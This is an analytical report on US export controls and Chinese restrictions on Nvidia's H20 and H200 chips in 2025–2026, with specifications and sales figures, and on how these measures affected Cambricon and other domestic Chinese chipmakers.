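# Beijing's 2025 campaign against Nvidia's H20 chip and its effect on Cambricon

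## The H20, Cambricon and the US licensing reversals up to August 2025

The H20 is an AI accelerator that the American company Nvidia designed for sale in China. The US government halted its export in April 2025 and agreed in July to let sales resume. Within weeks, Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and reportedly told Chinese firms to avoid it. Around the same time Cambricon, a Chinese designer of competing chips, became profitable after years of losses and began to grow very fast. Beijing's campaign against the H20 may have helped Cambricon, but the company's sales also depend on US export controls, a boom in AI spending and the limited output of China's chip factories, some of which were factors well before July 2025.

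### What the chips do

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the calculations for training, which builds an AI model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model for users. Most of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of these multiplications at once. Its computing speed is the number of operations it completes per second. Its memory holds the model while the model runs. Epoch AI defines memory bandwidth as the maximum rate at which data can move between that memory and the parts of the chip that calculate.

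Between August and October 2022, Washington announced licence requirements for exports to China of the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best data-centre chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, cut-down versions for Chinese customers, but new rules a year later covered those too, as Nvidia (2025) recounted in its quarterly report to July 2025. A licence requirement works as a ban as long as the government grants no licences.

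The H20 was Nvidia's next attempt at a chip that complied with US export limits. Late in 2023 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia already had samples of the H20 and two smaller chips and would start mass production within a month. The limits then applied mainly to processing power, so Nvidia reduced that and kept the memory fast. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives the official specification and a price of around $12,000. The figures below compare the H20 with the H200, a stronger chip of the same Hopper generation that Washington did not license for China until after the H20 episode. The H200 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H200*.

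| | H20 | H200 | Siyuan 590 (Cambricon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed (8-bit operations per second) | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | Unconfirmed; rough estimates run from 590 to 990 trillion |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | Unconfirmed |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | Unconfirmed; probably below the H20 |

The H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 at computing, in line with the "over six times" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, but its bandwidth is only a fifth higher.

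The Siyuan 590 was Cambricon's main chip in 2025, and its performance figures are much less certain. Slides from the ZOMI Course, a Chinese course on AI hardware, list its computing power as awaited, but give 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its predecessor, the Siyuan 290. The market research firm TrendForce estimates a gain of 15 to 20% over the 290, or roughly 590 to 615 trillion. China AI Semiconductor (2026), an aggregator site, rates the Siyuan 590 at 40 to 50% of an H100. If that rating refers to 8-bit speed, it implies roughly 790 to 990 trillion, since the H100 and H200 share the same processor die. Neither estimate is very reliable, but both put the Siyuan 590 well above the H20 in raw computing power and well below the H200.

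*How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* ranks the Siyuan 590 behind Huawei's Ascend 910C, whose memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second is already lower than the H20's. The same article states that Chinese chips can match the H20, which is plausible for processing power but less so for memory bandwidth, at least in Cambricon's case.

Bandwidth matters so much because a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's stored numbers out of memory, but it does only about two operations with each number. A model with 70 billion such numbers, at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read through it about 57 times a second, so a single user gets at most 57 tokens a second. Producing them takes some 8 trillion operations a second, less than 3% of what the chip can do. An H200 has nearly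 seven times the computing speed but would manage about 69 tokens a second, an improvement of 20%.

The example makes the H20 look somewhat better than it is. Companies that run models for the public process many requests together, so each pass through memory serves all of them and computing speed starts to matter. On the same assumptions, and ignoring the memory that each conversation takes up, the H20 would reach its computing limit at about 37 simultaneous requests and the H200 at about 206. Training depends even more on computing speed, because the chip processes long stretches of text in parallel and does many operations for every number it reads. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) therefore treats bandwidth as the usual bottleneck for inference and processing speed as the usual one for training. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2023 that one of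 Nvidia's new chips for China would run large language models over 20% faster than the H100, which Washington had banned.

### Cambricon before the summer of 2025

Cambricon is a Beijing company founded in 2016 and listed in Shanghai. *寒武纪（688256）*, a Chinese broker's report from June 2025, describes three lines of business: accelerators and complete training machines for data centres, smaller chips for uses such as factories and smart homes, and licensed designs and software (Fang, 2025). The software includes Neuware, the platform developers use to program Cambricon's chips.

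Cambricon designs chips but relies on contract manufacturers, or foundries, to make them, and US policy has strongly influenced which foundry it can use. In 2022 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to ship it products subject to US export rules. The ZOMI slides still list the Siyuan 590 as a 7-nanometre chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. TrendForce estimates that SMIC, China's largest foundry, now makes the chip on a process called N+2 and has produced it in volume since the third quarter of 2024. Cambricon therefore depends on SMIC's capacity and yields (the share of working chips on each wafer), as Tom's Hardware points out. US limits on Nvidia's exports bring Cambricon customers, but the Entity List restricts how many chips it can have made.

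Cambricon lost money for most of its life. In early 2024 it was still making losses and had just lost Huawei as a major customer, according to Tom's Hardware, and it turned a quarterly profit only at the end of that year. Investors noticed the change before Washington reopened the market to the H20 and before Beijing's summer campaign against the chip. Fang records a share price of 585.50 yuan on 27 June 2025, more than three times the low of the preceding twelve months, though well short of the high of 818.87.

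### Washington closes the market and reopens it

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that reached the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data) or a combination of the two. It therefore targeted bandwidth, which Nvidia had left intact. According to Nvidia's regulatory filing, reproduced in TipRanks (2025), the government cited the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later it told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement applied to AMD's comparable MI308 chip as well, and that Nvidia's shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading.

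Nvidia first estimated that the new rule would cost it $5.5 billion, but the charge it took in the quarter to 27 April was $4.5 billion, for H20 stock it no longer expected to sell and supplies it had already committed to buy. In its results for that quarter, Nvidia (2025) also disclosed $4.6 billion of H20 sales made before the rule, another $2.5 billion that it had been unable to ship, and an expected loss of about $8 billion in H20 revenue in the following quarter. These figures suggest Chinese demand of $7 billion or more a quarter. Some of that may have been stockpiling by buyers who expected restrictions, so demand in a calmer year may have been lower.

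The reversal came in mid-July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump in Washington. In a post late on 14 July, Nvidia announced that it was filing applications to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of licences. Huang repeated the news on Chinese state television, and Nvidia's shares rose by more than 4% the next day, according to AP's *Nvidia to resume highly desired AI computer chip sales to China* (2025). Officials began reviewing the applications only in late July, and Nvidia says the government granted the first licences in August.

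In August the administration said it would let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15% of the proceeds, Fortune (2025) reported. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 27 August that officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15%, but that no regulation yet required it. Nvidia warned investors that such a request could expose it to litigation and help competitors that faced no similar levy.

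By then a few Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. Its only H20 sales in the quarter to 27 July, about $650 million, went to a customer outside China. Kress left the chip out of the forecast for the next quarter but thought $2 billion to $5 billion of sales were possible if the geopolitical obstacles cleared. The US government's 15% share of those sales would have been $300 million to $750 million.

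### The case for selling and the case against

The administration wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued in a television interview on 15 July that the United States should therefore sell China some chips while holding back its best. Huang had been making a version of this argument for years. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia's chips with the company's own tools, called CUDA, and moving that software to another maker's chips takes work. On this view, a Chinese engineer who can buy an H20 has little reason to learn Cambricon's Neuware, and blocking H20 sales would push developers towards Cambricon and Huawei. Nvidia also warned investors in its filings that licensing rules encourage customers in China to look for alternatives. The company had billions of dollars at stake, which is a reason to examine its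 argument closely but does not make it wrong.

Opponents in Congress included John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He wrote to Lutnick on 18 July that the April ban had been right and that the chips would help China train models for its military. Ten days later a group of former officials and security specialists, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Lutnick to restore the ban.

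Much of their case rested on the H20's performance at inference. The chip is weak in processing power, but Jimmy Goodrich, an export-control specialist whose interview TBPN Digest (2025) summarised, considered it the best inference chip in the world by cost per token. He thought the danger was more to security than to the economy, and worried about AI agents running on H20s at scale in cyber operations and drone networks. Some also thought the chip could be used for training. In April a policy group had alleged that Tencent was running H20s at a site for training a large model, and that this probably violated existing limits on chips for supercomputers, according to a Reuters story in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

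The two camps also disagreed about whether H20s sold in China replace Chinese chips or add to the country's computing power. The Institute for Progress, writing about the H200 in December 2025, argued that American chips add to it. It estimated that China's output of AI chips would reach only 1 to 4% of US production in 2025, so far below demand that Chinese designers could sell whatever their foundries made. If that is right, neither admitting nor blocking the H20 should change Cambricon's sales much in the short run, because SMIC's production capacity limits them.

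The argument is incomplete, though, because Chinese designers compete for the same scarce foundry capacity, and a large buyer that loses access to Nvidia may commit early to one of them, pay more, or put its engineers to work on that firm's software. Lutnick's case for selling depends on these slower effects, which a count of chips produced in a single year would not measure.

Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in mid-July that Chinese firms were scrambling to order the H20, and on 29 July that Nvidia had ordered another 300,000 of the chips from TSMC to meet the demand. US policy now allowed the sales, though licensing paperwork remained. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet and data regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's security.

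## How Beijing turned firms away from the H20, July to December 2025

Chinese agencies publicly announced only two of their steps against Nvidia in the second half of 2025, the summons of 31 July and an antitrust finding in September. The other steps are known only from news reports with unnamed sources, and these sometimes differ on how far an order went.

### The summons and the backdoor allegation

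The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gave its reasons for summoning Nvidia in a short statement, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates in full. The CAC said that US lawmakers had called for advanced chips sold abroad to carry tracking and location functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". It told Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s it sold to China and to submit supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a device or control it without the owner's knowledge.

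In May, two members of the House of Representatives, Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, had indeed introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require high-end chips to have mechanisms for detecting smuggling. According to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, the bill had not advanced since. The White House's AI Action Plan, published a week before the summons, recommended using "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The word "existing" gives the CAC's worry some support. But a feature that verifies a chip's location does not switch the chip off, and Congress would have less need for a new law if Nvidia's chips already reported their location.

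The claim about remote shutdown had much less evidence behind it. The CAC did not name its experts or publish any test of the H20, and nobody appears to have published evidence of a backdoor in the chip since. Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a built-in off switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and contrasted such switches with monitoring software that customers choose to run. Nvidia's denial cannot settle the matter, particularly when billions of dollars of its sales are at stake, but the CAC made the accusation and offered nothing that outsiders could check.

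The summons had little legal force. The CAC invoked the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, each of which lets officials summon a company when they find significant risks and require it to fix them. Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty. Geopolitechs puts the largest fine Nvidia faced under the relevant provisions at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000).

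A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious than the summons. The CAC opened one into Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that the company had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, and many other Chinese companies became wary of dealing with it. The CAC announced no such review of Nvidia when it issued the summons, so a Chinese company could still legally buy an H20 on 1 August, but it had reason to wonder whether the chip would soon be restricted as Micron's products had been. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had warned on its WeChat account that foreign chips might contain backdoors and had suggested domestic ones for positions that handle secrets.

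### Notices and frozen orders

Chinese authorities had also sent firms notices over the previous few weeks discouraging use of the H20, Bloomberg reported on 12 August in *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices were strictest about government and national security work, whether done by state enterprises or private companies, but did not ban the chip outright. According to the full article, which Advisor Perspectives carried, officials used some of the letters to ask companies why they bought H20s over local alternatives, whether they needed to, and whether they had found security problems in the hardware.

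Bloomberg based the story on more than half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the policy discussions. Reuters could not immediately confirm it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China urges local firms not to use Nvidia’s H20 chips*, and neither the CAC nor the industry ministry answered Bloomberg's questions. Nvidia did not deny that the notices existed, but said that the H20 was not for military use or government infrastructure and that China had never relied on American chips for government operations. If so, the strictest part of the guidance cost Nvidia little. The larger risk to the company was that the guidance would extend to commercial work, and one person with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that officials had begun to discuss applying it more widely.

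Such pressure began before the summer of 2025. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that officials were urging firms to choose domestic chips over the H20, and Beijing had introduced energy-efficiency standards that the chip does not meet. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* mentions a requirement that Chinese data centres buy at least half of their AI chips from domestic makers.

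On 21 August, the Financial Times published a story that went further than Bloomberg's. As retold in Fudzilla's *China turns off Nvidia over loudmouth US trade chief* (2025), the CAC had told large internet companies, including ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Alibaba, to freeze their H20 purchases on national security grounds. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology privately repeated the warning, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, urged companies to avoid all Nvidia products. Major firms cancelled or sharply cut their orders, weeks after reports of a scramble to buy the chip.

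All of this was "window guidance", the Chinese term for informal instructions from officials to firms. It had no published text and no stated penalty, but ByteDance and Alibaba could not easily ignore it because the CAC regulates their online platforms. One person close to the matter told the Financial Times that the informality left room for changes, depending on trade talks and Washington's next moves. Beijing was also divided. The commerce and foreign ministries had taken a friendlier line towards Nvidia and had welcomed Huang in July.

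Bloomberg's report of discouraging letters and the Financial Times' report of a freeze could both be accurate. The letters went to a range of firms, while the freeze applied to the biggest platforms, and officials may have hardened their position between the two stories. It is impossible to be sure without the documents.

The Financial Times also suggested that Lutnick's television interview on 15 July triggered the campaign. He had said that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". Senior Chinese officials found this "insulting", according to the newspaper's sources, and the three agencies then moved to restrict purchases. Tom's Hardware points out that talk of addiction recalls the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced China to legalise opium.

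The state security warning, the summons and the notices all followed Lutnick's remarks within about a month, which suggests that the remarks influenced the campaign. They cannot have started the policy, because officials had been pursuing it since at least September 2024. A source close to the regulators said only that the speech gave regulators "one more reason" to push domestic chips. Lutnick may well have made the campaign faster and harsher. He had also told Chinese officials in public that dependence was the goal, which made it easier to argue for domestic chips inside the government.

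In the week of the Financial Times story, Nvidia told Samsung and the American firm Amkor to stop work on the H20, according to unidentified sources cited by The Information and relayed in a Bloomberg story in Advisor Perspectives (2025). Samsung supplies the chip's memory, and Amkor does the packaging, which joins the memory and processor into one unit. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Asks Samsung, Amkor, and Foxconn to Pause H20 Production* (2025) adds Foxconn to the list. Nvidia was reportedly still ordering more H20s from TSMC in late July, so its view of Chinese demand had changed within about a month. The pause probably did not limit sales by itself, because Nvidia still had H20s left over from before the April ban.

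### Wider measures from September

On 15 September the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces China's competition law, announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken that law. The regulator had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in 2020 with conditions attached, and now said that Nvidia had violated them, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025). The regulator opened a further investigation but did not tell anyone to stop buying H20s.

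The case against Nvidia seems to have rested partly on the weakness of the products it sold in China. Game Industry Library (2026), summarising Nvidia's annual report, links the preliminary findings to the company's compliance with US export controls, which required degraded products for the Chinese market, and mentions possible fines and business restrictions. The reductions in performance that made the H20 legal to export may therefore have helped put Nvidia in breach of its promises to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) noted that American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid when the findings were announced. Beijing may also have used the announcement as leverage in those talks.

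Two days later the Financial Times reported a much more direct order. Citing three people with knowledge of the matter, it wrote that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to end their tests and orders of the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer chip that Nvidia had tailored for China (Wu, Leng and Bradshaw, 2025, *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips*). Several companies had indicated that they would order tens of thousands of the chips and had begun testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers, but they told the suppliers to stop after the CAC's instruction. In *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025), Bloomberg confirmed the instruction through its own sources and described the RTX Pro 6000D as a workstation chip that buyers can repurpose for AI.

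This order is one of the better-supported unannounced measures, but its scope is uncertain. The Financial Times first wrote that it covered "all" Nvidia AI chips and then removed the word, so Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) carries a correction. In October the Financial Times again described the September order as covering all Nvidia products. The difference was probably small for companies buying AI chips, because the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D were the two that Nvidia had designed for them under US rules. The order also may not have cost Nvidia much. A Reuters story in *China Blocks Nvidia AI Chip Purchases* reported that demand for the RTX Pro 6000D was already lukewarm and that some large firms had chosen not to order it.

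By then, regulators had asked Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu how their chips compared with Nvidia's models for China. One person told Wu and colleagues that officials had concluded the domestic chips were as good or better, though this is doubtful for memory bandwidth. An executive at one of the technology companies said people had earlier hoped for new Nvidia supplies if relations improved, but it was now "all hands on deck to build the domestic system".

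By October, customs officers had been making strict checks on chip shipments at ports for several weeks, according to three people cited in the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. The checks, which customs coordinated with the CAC, were first meant to ensure that companies had stopped ordering the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. Officers had previously done little to stop chip imports as long as the importer paid the duties. Some were now also checking past shipments for false declarations. Customs did not respond to questions, and Nvidia declined to comment.

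One source said the inspections had since widened to all advanced chips, partly to catch smuggled ones. The Financial Times had reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's best AI chips reached Chinese buyers illegally in the three months from May. Chinese customs were thus helping to block chips that Washington had banned from export. This also closed off an alternative for companies that had given up the H20.

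The broadest measure came to light on 5 November, when Reuters reported guidance that new data centres with any state funding must use only domestic AI chips (carried by Free Malaysia Today as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. One private developer in the north-west, which had received state money and planned to use Nvidia chips, put its project on hold before breaking ground.

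Unlike the August notices, this guidance did not let early-stage projects justify using a foreign chip, and it covered AMD and Intel as well as Nvidia. It could have affected many projects, because most Chinese data centres have had some state funding, and Reuters counted more than $100 billion of such funding for AI projects since 2021. But the story relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the agency responsible and did not know whether the rule applied nationwide. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, still uses "reportedly" for the August notices, the September order and the November bar.

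### What Nvidia sold

Nvidia's accounts are firmer evidence than any of these reports. Its financial year ends in late January, so the last quarter in the table includes a few weeks of 2026.

| Quarter | H20 sales to China | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | $4.6 billion | US licence requirement from 9 April |
| May to July 2025 | None | US licence requirement |
| August to October 2025 | About $50 million | Chinese guidance; few US licences at first |
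| November 2025 to January 2026 | Roughly $10 million | Chinese guidance |

The last figure is an inference. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in Nvidia's annual report, gives about $60 million for all H20 revenue under the licences that Washington granted in August. Subtracting the $50 million Nvidia reported for August to October leaves $10 million, though both numbers are rounded.

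Washington caused the losses up to July. By Nvidia's estimates, the licence requirement cost it about $10.5 billion in H20 sales over the first two of these quarters, nearly all of it before the CAC issued its summons.

From August, the main obstacle to H20 sales was increasingly on the Chinese side. Between August and October, Nvidia sold only about 1 to 2.5% of the $2 billion to $5 billion in H20s it had thought possible. Kress said in NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that large orders "never materialized", and blamed geopolitics and "the increasingly competitive market in China".

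Beijing's guidance probably explains most, but not necessarily all, of this shortfall. In late August many customers still lacked US licences, and the terms of Washington's 15% share remained unsettled. Some buyers may also have wanted a better chip; Fudzilla mentions companies that held back to see whether Washington would allow a reduced version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation. Others had tested Huawei's and Cambricon's chips after the April ban and found them more usable for inference than expected, which would have cut H20 orders even without a call from the CAC.

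Nvidia gave no similar estimate for November to January and left Chinese data-centre chips out of its forecast. If it could have sold another $2 billion to $5 billion in that quarter, the lost sales since August would total $4 billion to $10 billion. Even the top of that range is slightly below what the US licence requirement had cost Nvidia between April and July.

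## The H200 in 2026 and the competing explanations of Beijing's policy

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The announcement followed a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang, according to the Reuters story *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). The H200 has more than six times the computing speed of the H20. By the end of the year Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, Reuters reported in *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* (The Standard).

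### The American licences

Until January 2026 US officials normally refused applications to sell chips like the H200 to China, under a "presumption of denial". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, introduced case-by-case review for chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 qualifies, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second and a total processing performance of about 15,800 (1,979 times 8).

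To sell the H200 to China, Nvidia had to certify that these sales would not delay orders from American customers and would total no more than half of its H200 sales for use in the United States. Buyers could not serve the Chinese military and had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory also had to test samples from each shipment in the United States.

The testing requirement gave Washington a way to collect its 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the new policy applied only to exports from the United States, so the chips had to enter the country first. On 14 January Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips not intended for use in the United States, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) concludes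 that the tariff would presumably apply to H200s arriving for testing. At $27,000 a chip, the tariff would be up to $6,750. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff was probably easier to defend in court than the 15% share officials had wanted from H20 sales.

By May the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), reported three more approvals, including one for a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. American permission was therefore no longer the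 main obstacle for the biggest Chinese buyers.

### Beijing's limits

A week before the American rule took effect, Chinese officials had reportedly told technology firms to pause their H200 orders (Nusca, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*, 2026). On 13 January they called companies to meetings and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. That week customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 could not enter the country. One of Reuters' sources said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". Officials gave no reasons. They were discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development.

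Nvidia shipped almost no H200s to China over the next six months. Kress told investors in May that the H200 had earned Nvidia no revenue in China and that she did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports. In mid-July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few".

Beijing's position had started to soften by then. On 8 July The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. Each company had to state how many chips it needed and why. The total might be under 200,000, whereas a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The companies could buy the chips for training, but officials wanted them to give priority to Chinese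 processors for inference.

ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200s by August, as Moon reported in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026), citing the Financial Times. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. Many went to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

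About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people cited in a Reuters story that AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries. Chinese companies still wanted the H200, since a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the server, or four times the price in the December 2025 orders.

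Nvidia's accounts show that it did make some large deliveries. In the quarter to 25 October it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. At $27,000 a chip, that would be about 89,000 H200s, enough for several companies to receive 10,000 each. The Hong Kong stockpile, put at 600,000 chips, would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, far more than these sales. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of those chips as sales, or the estimate of the stockpile may be too high.

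Kress disclosed the $2.4 billion on 17 November, a week after Huang's resignation had made her interim chief executive. She also announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, without explaining why or for how long. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) described the new management as clearly more cautious about the Chinese market, and Nvidia's board had just set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. The company also had little reason to send more chips when so many were already stuck in Hong Kong. Beijing's import limits probably contributed to the halt, but Nvidia made the decision and may have had American politics in mind.

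### Workstation cards and rented chips

While the H200s were delayed, Chinese companies tried to buy a weaker chip. Reuters reported in *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) that the three companies had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion at about $11,400 each. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million cards. The RTX Pro 5500 is made for workstations rather than large data-centre clusters, but it complies with US export limits.

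Few of these cards will arrive soon. One source told Reuters that Nvidia expected to fill 5 to 10% of the orders, and another said it could make at most three million cards in 2027 for the whole world. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) put deliveries by early 2027 at tens of thousands. The order total probably also overstates demand, because buyers who expect to receive 5% of what they order have good reason to order more than they need.

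Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, but a US rule restricting this took effect on 19 November. The rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

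The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, at one site or across sites that work as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s would reach it. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying American companies.

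### What the H200 ruled out

The H20's weakness cannot have been Beijing's only objection to it, because Beijing also kept out most H200s, a more powerful chip, even though Chinese companies had ordered two million of them. In 2025, weakness alone had been a possible explanation. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after Lutnick and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, publicly called it a "fourth-generation" product.

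The record does not fit a simple ban on Nvidia either. Beijing let in tens of thousands of H200s, and three companies that the CAC regulates would hardly have ordered $35 billion worth of another Nvidia product if they were sure it would never clear customs. The research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, according to Zhang's *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). Almost none of these can have been H200s, given Kessler's testimony in July. But Huang has described Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips as effectively nothing. IDC may have counted products that he leaves out.

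Four explanations remain, and analysts often combine them.

### Import substitution

One explanation of Beijing's policy is import substitution, which means replacing foreign goods with domestic ones by limiting imports or favouring local producers. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, gave a version of this explanation when he said that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outwitting American strategy, as Roy noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). Washington hoped that good chips would keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. If Beijing wants its own suppliers to win those developers, it has to refuse the chips the developers would most like to buy.

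If this was the motive, Beijing should restrict a chip more tightly the more business it could take from Chinese designers, and American concessions should make little difference. Both predictions held in January 2026, when Washington offered a far better chip and Beijing responded with a near-ban. Officials asked companies in August 2025 why they wanted H20s rather than local alternatives, and they asked much the same question about the H200 in July 2026. Bloomberg also attributed the delays in part to fears that an influx of American processors would hold back China's own industry.

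The main objection is that Chinese designers may not have needed the help, if the Institute for Progress is right that they could sell every chip they made anyway. But import limits also push buyers to adapt their software to Chinese chips, which would give Beijing a reason to keep the limits even during a shortage.

The RTX Pro 5500 is a bigger problem for this explanation. It costs less than half as much as an H200, and as a workstation card it is probably better suited to inference than to training large models, so it would compete for the work Beijing wants to reserve for Chinese chips. Officials may not have agreed to let the ordered cards in, and the CAC had already stopped purchases of a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D. If hundreds of thousands of RTX Pro 5500s enter China, Beijing's protection of its chipmakers will look much looser than its treatment of the H200 suggests.

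Zhang's article in the state-run Global Times instead credits strong demand and tighter US export controls with speeding up China's move to domestic chips, and does not mention Beijing's own import limits. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, told the paper that the industry was moving on from filling gaps left by "external restrictions" to competing on cost, delivery and efficiency. US controls did come before Beijing's limits, but this account cannot explain why 600,000 chips that Washington had approved for sale were sitting in Hong Kong.

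### Fear of tracking or shutdown

The CAC summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, and its security concerns may have been partly sincere. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, wrote in *For Nvidia* (2025) that sources close to the regulator worried mainly that the United States might one day threaten China by disabling Nvidia chips remotely. If so, the lack of a proven backdoor in the H20 matters less, because Congress was already considering a law that would add tracking functions to later chips. That summer the Ministry of State Security also warned more broadly of foreign devices that could switch on cameras and microphones or send back data when their makers signalled them.

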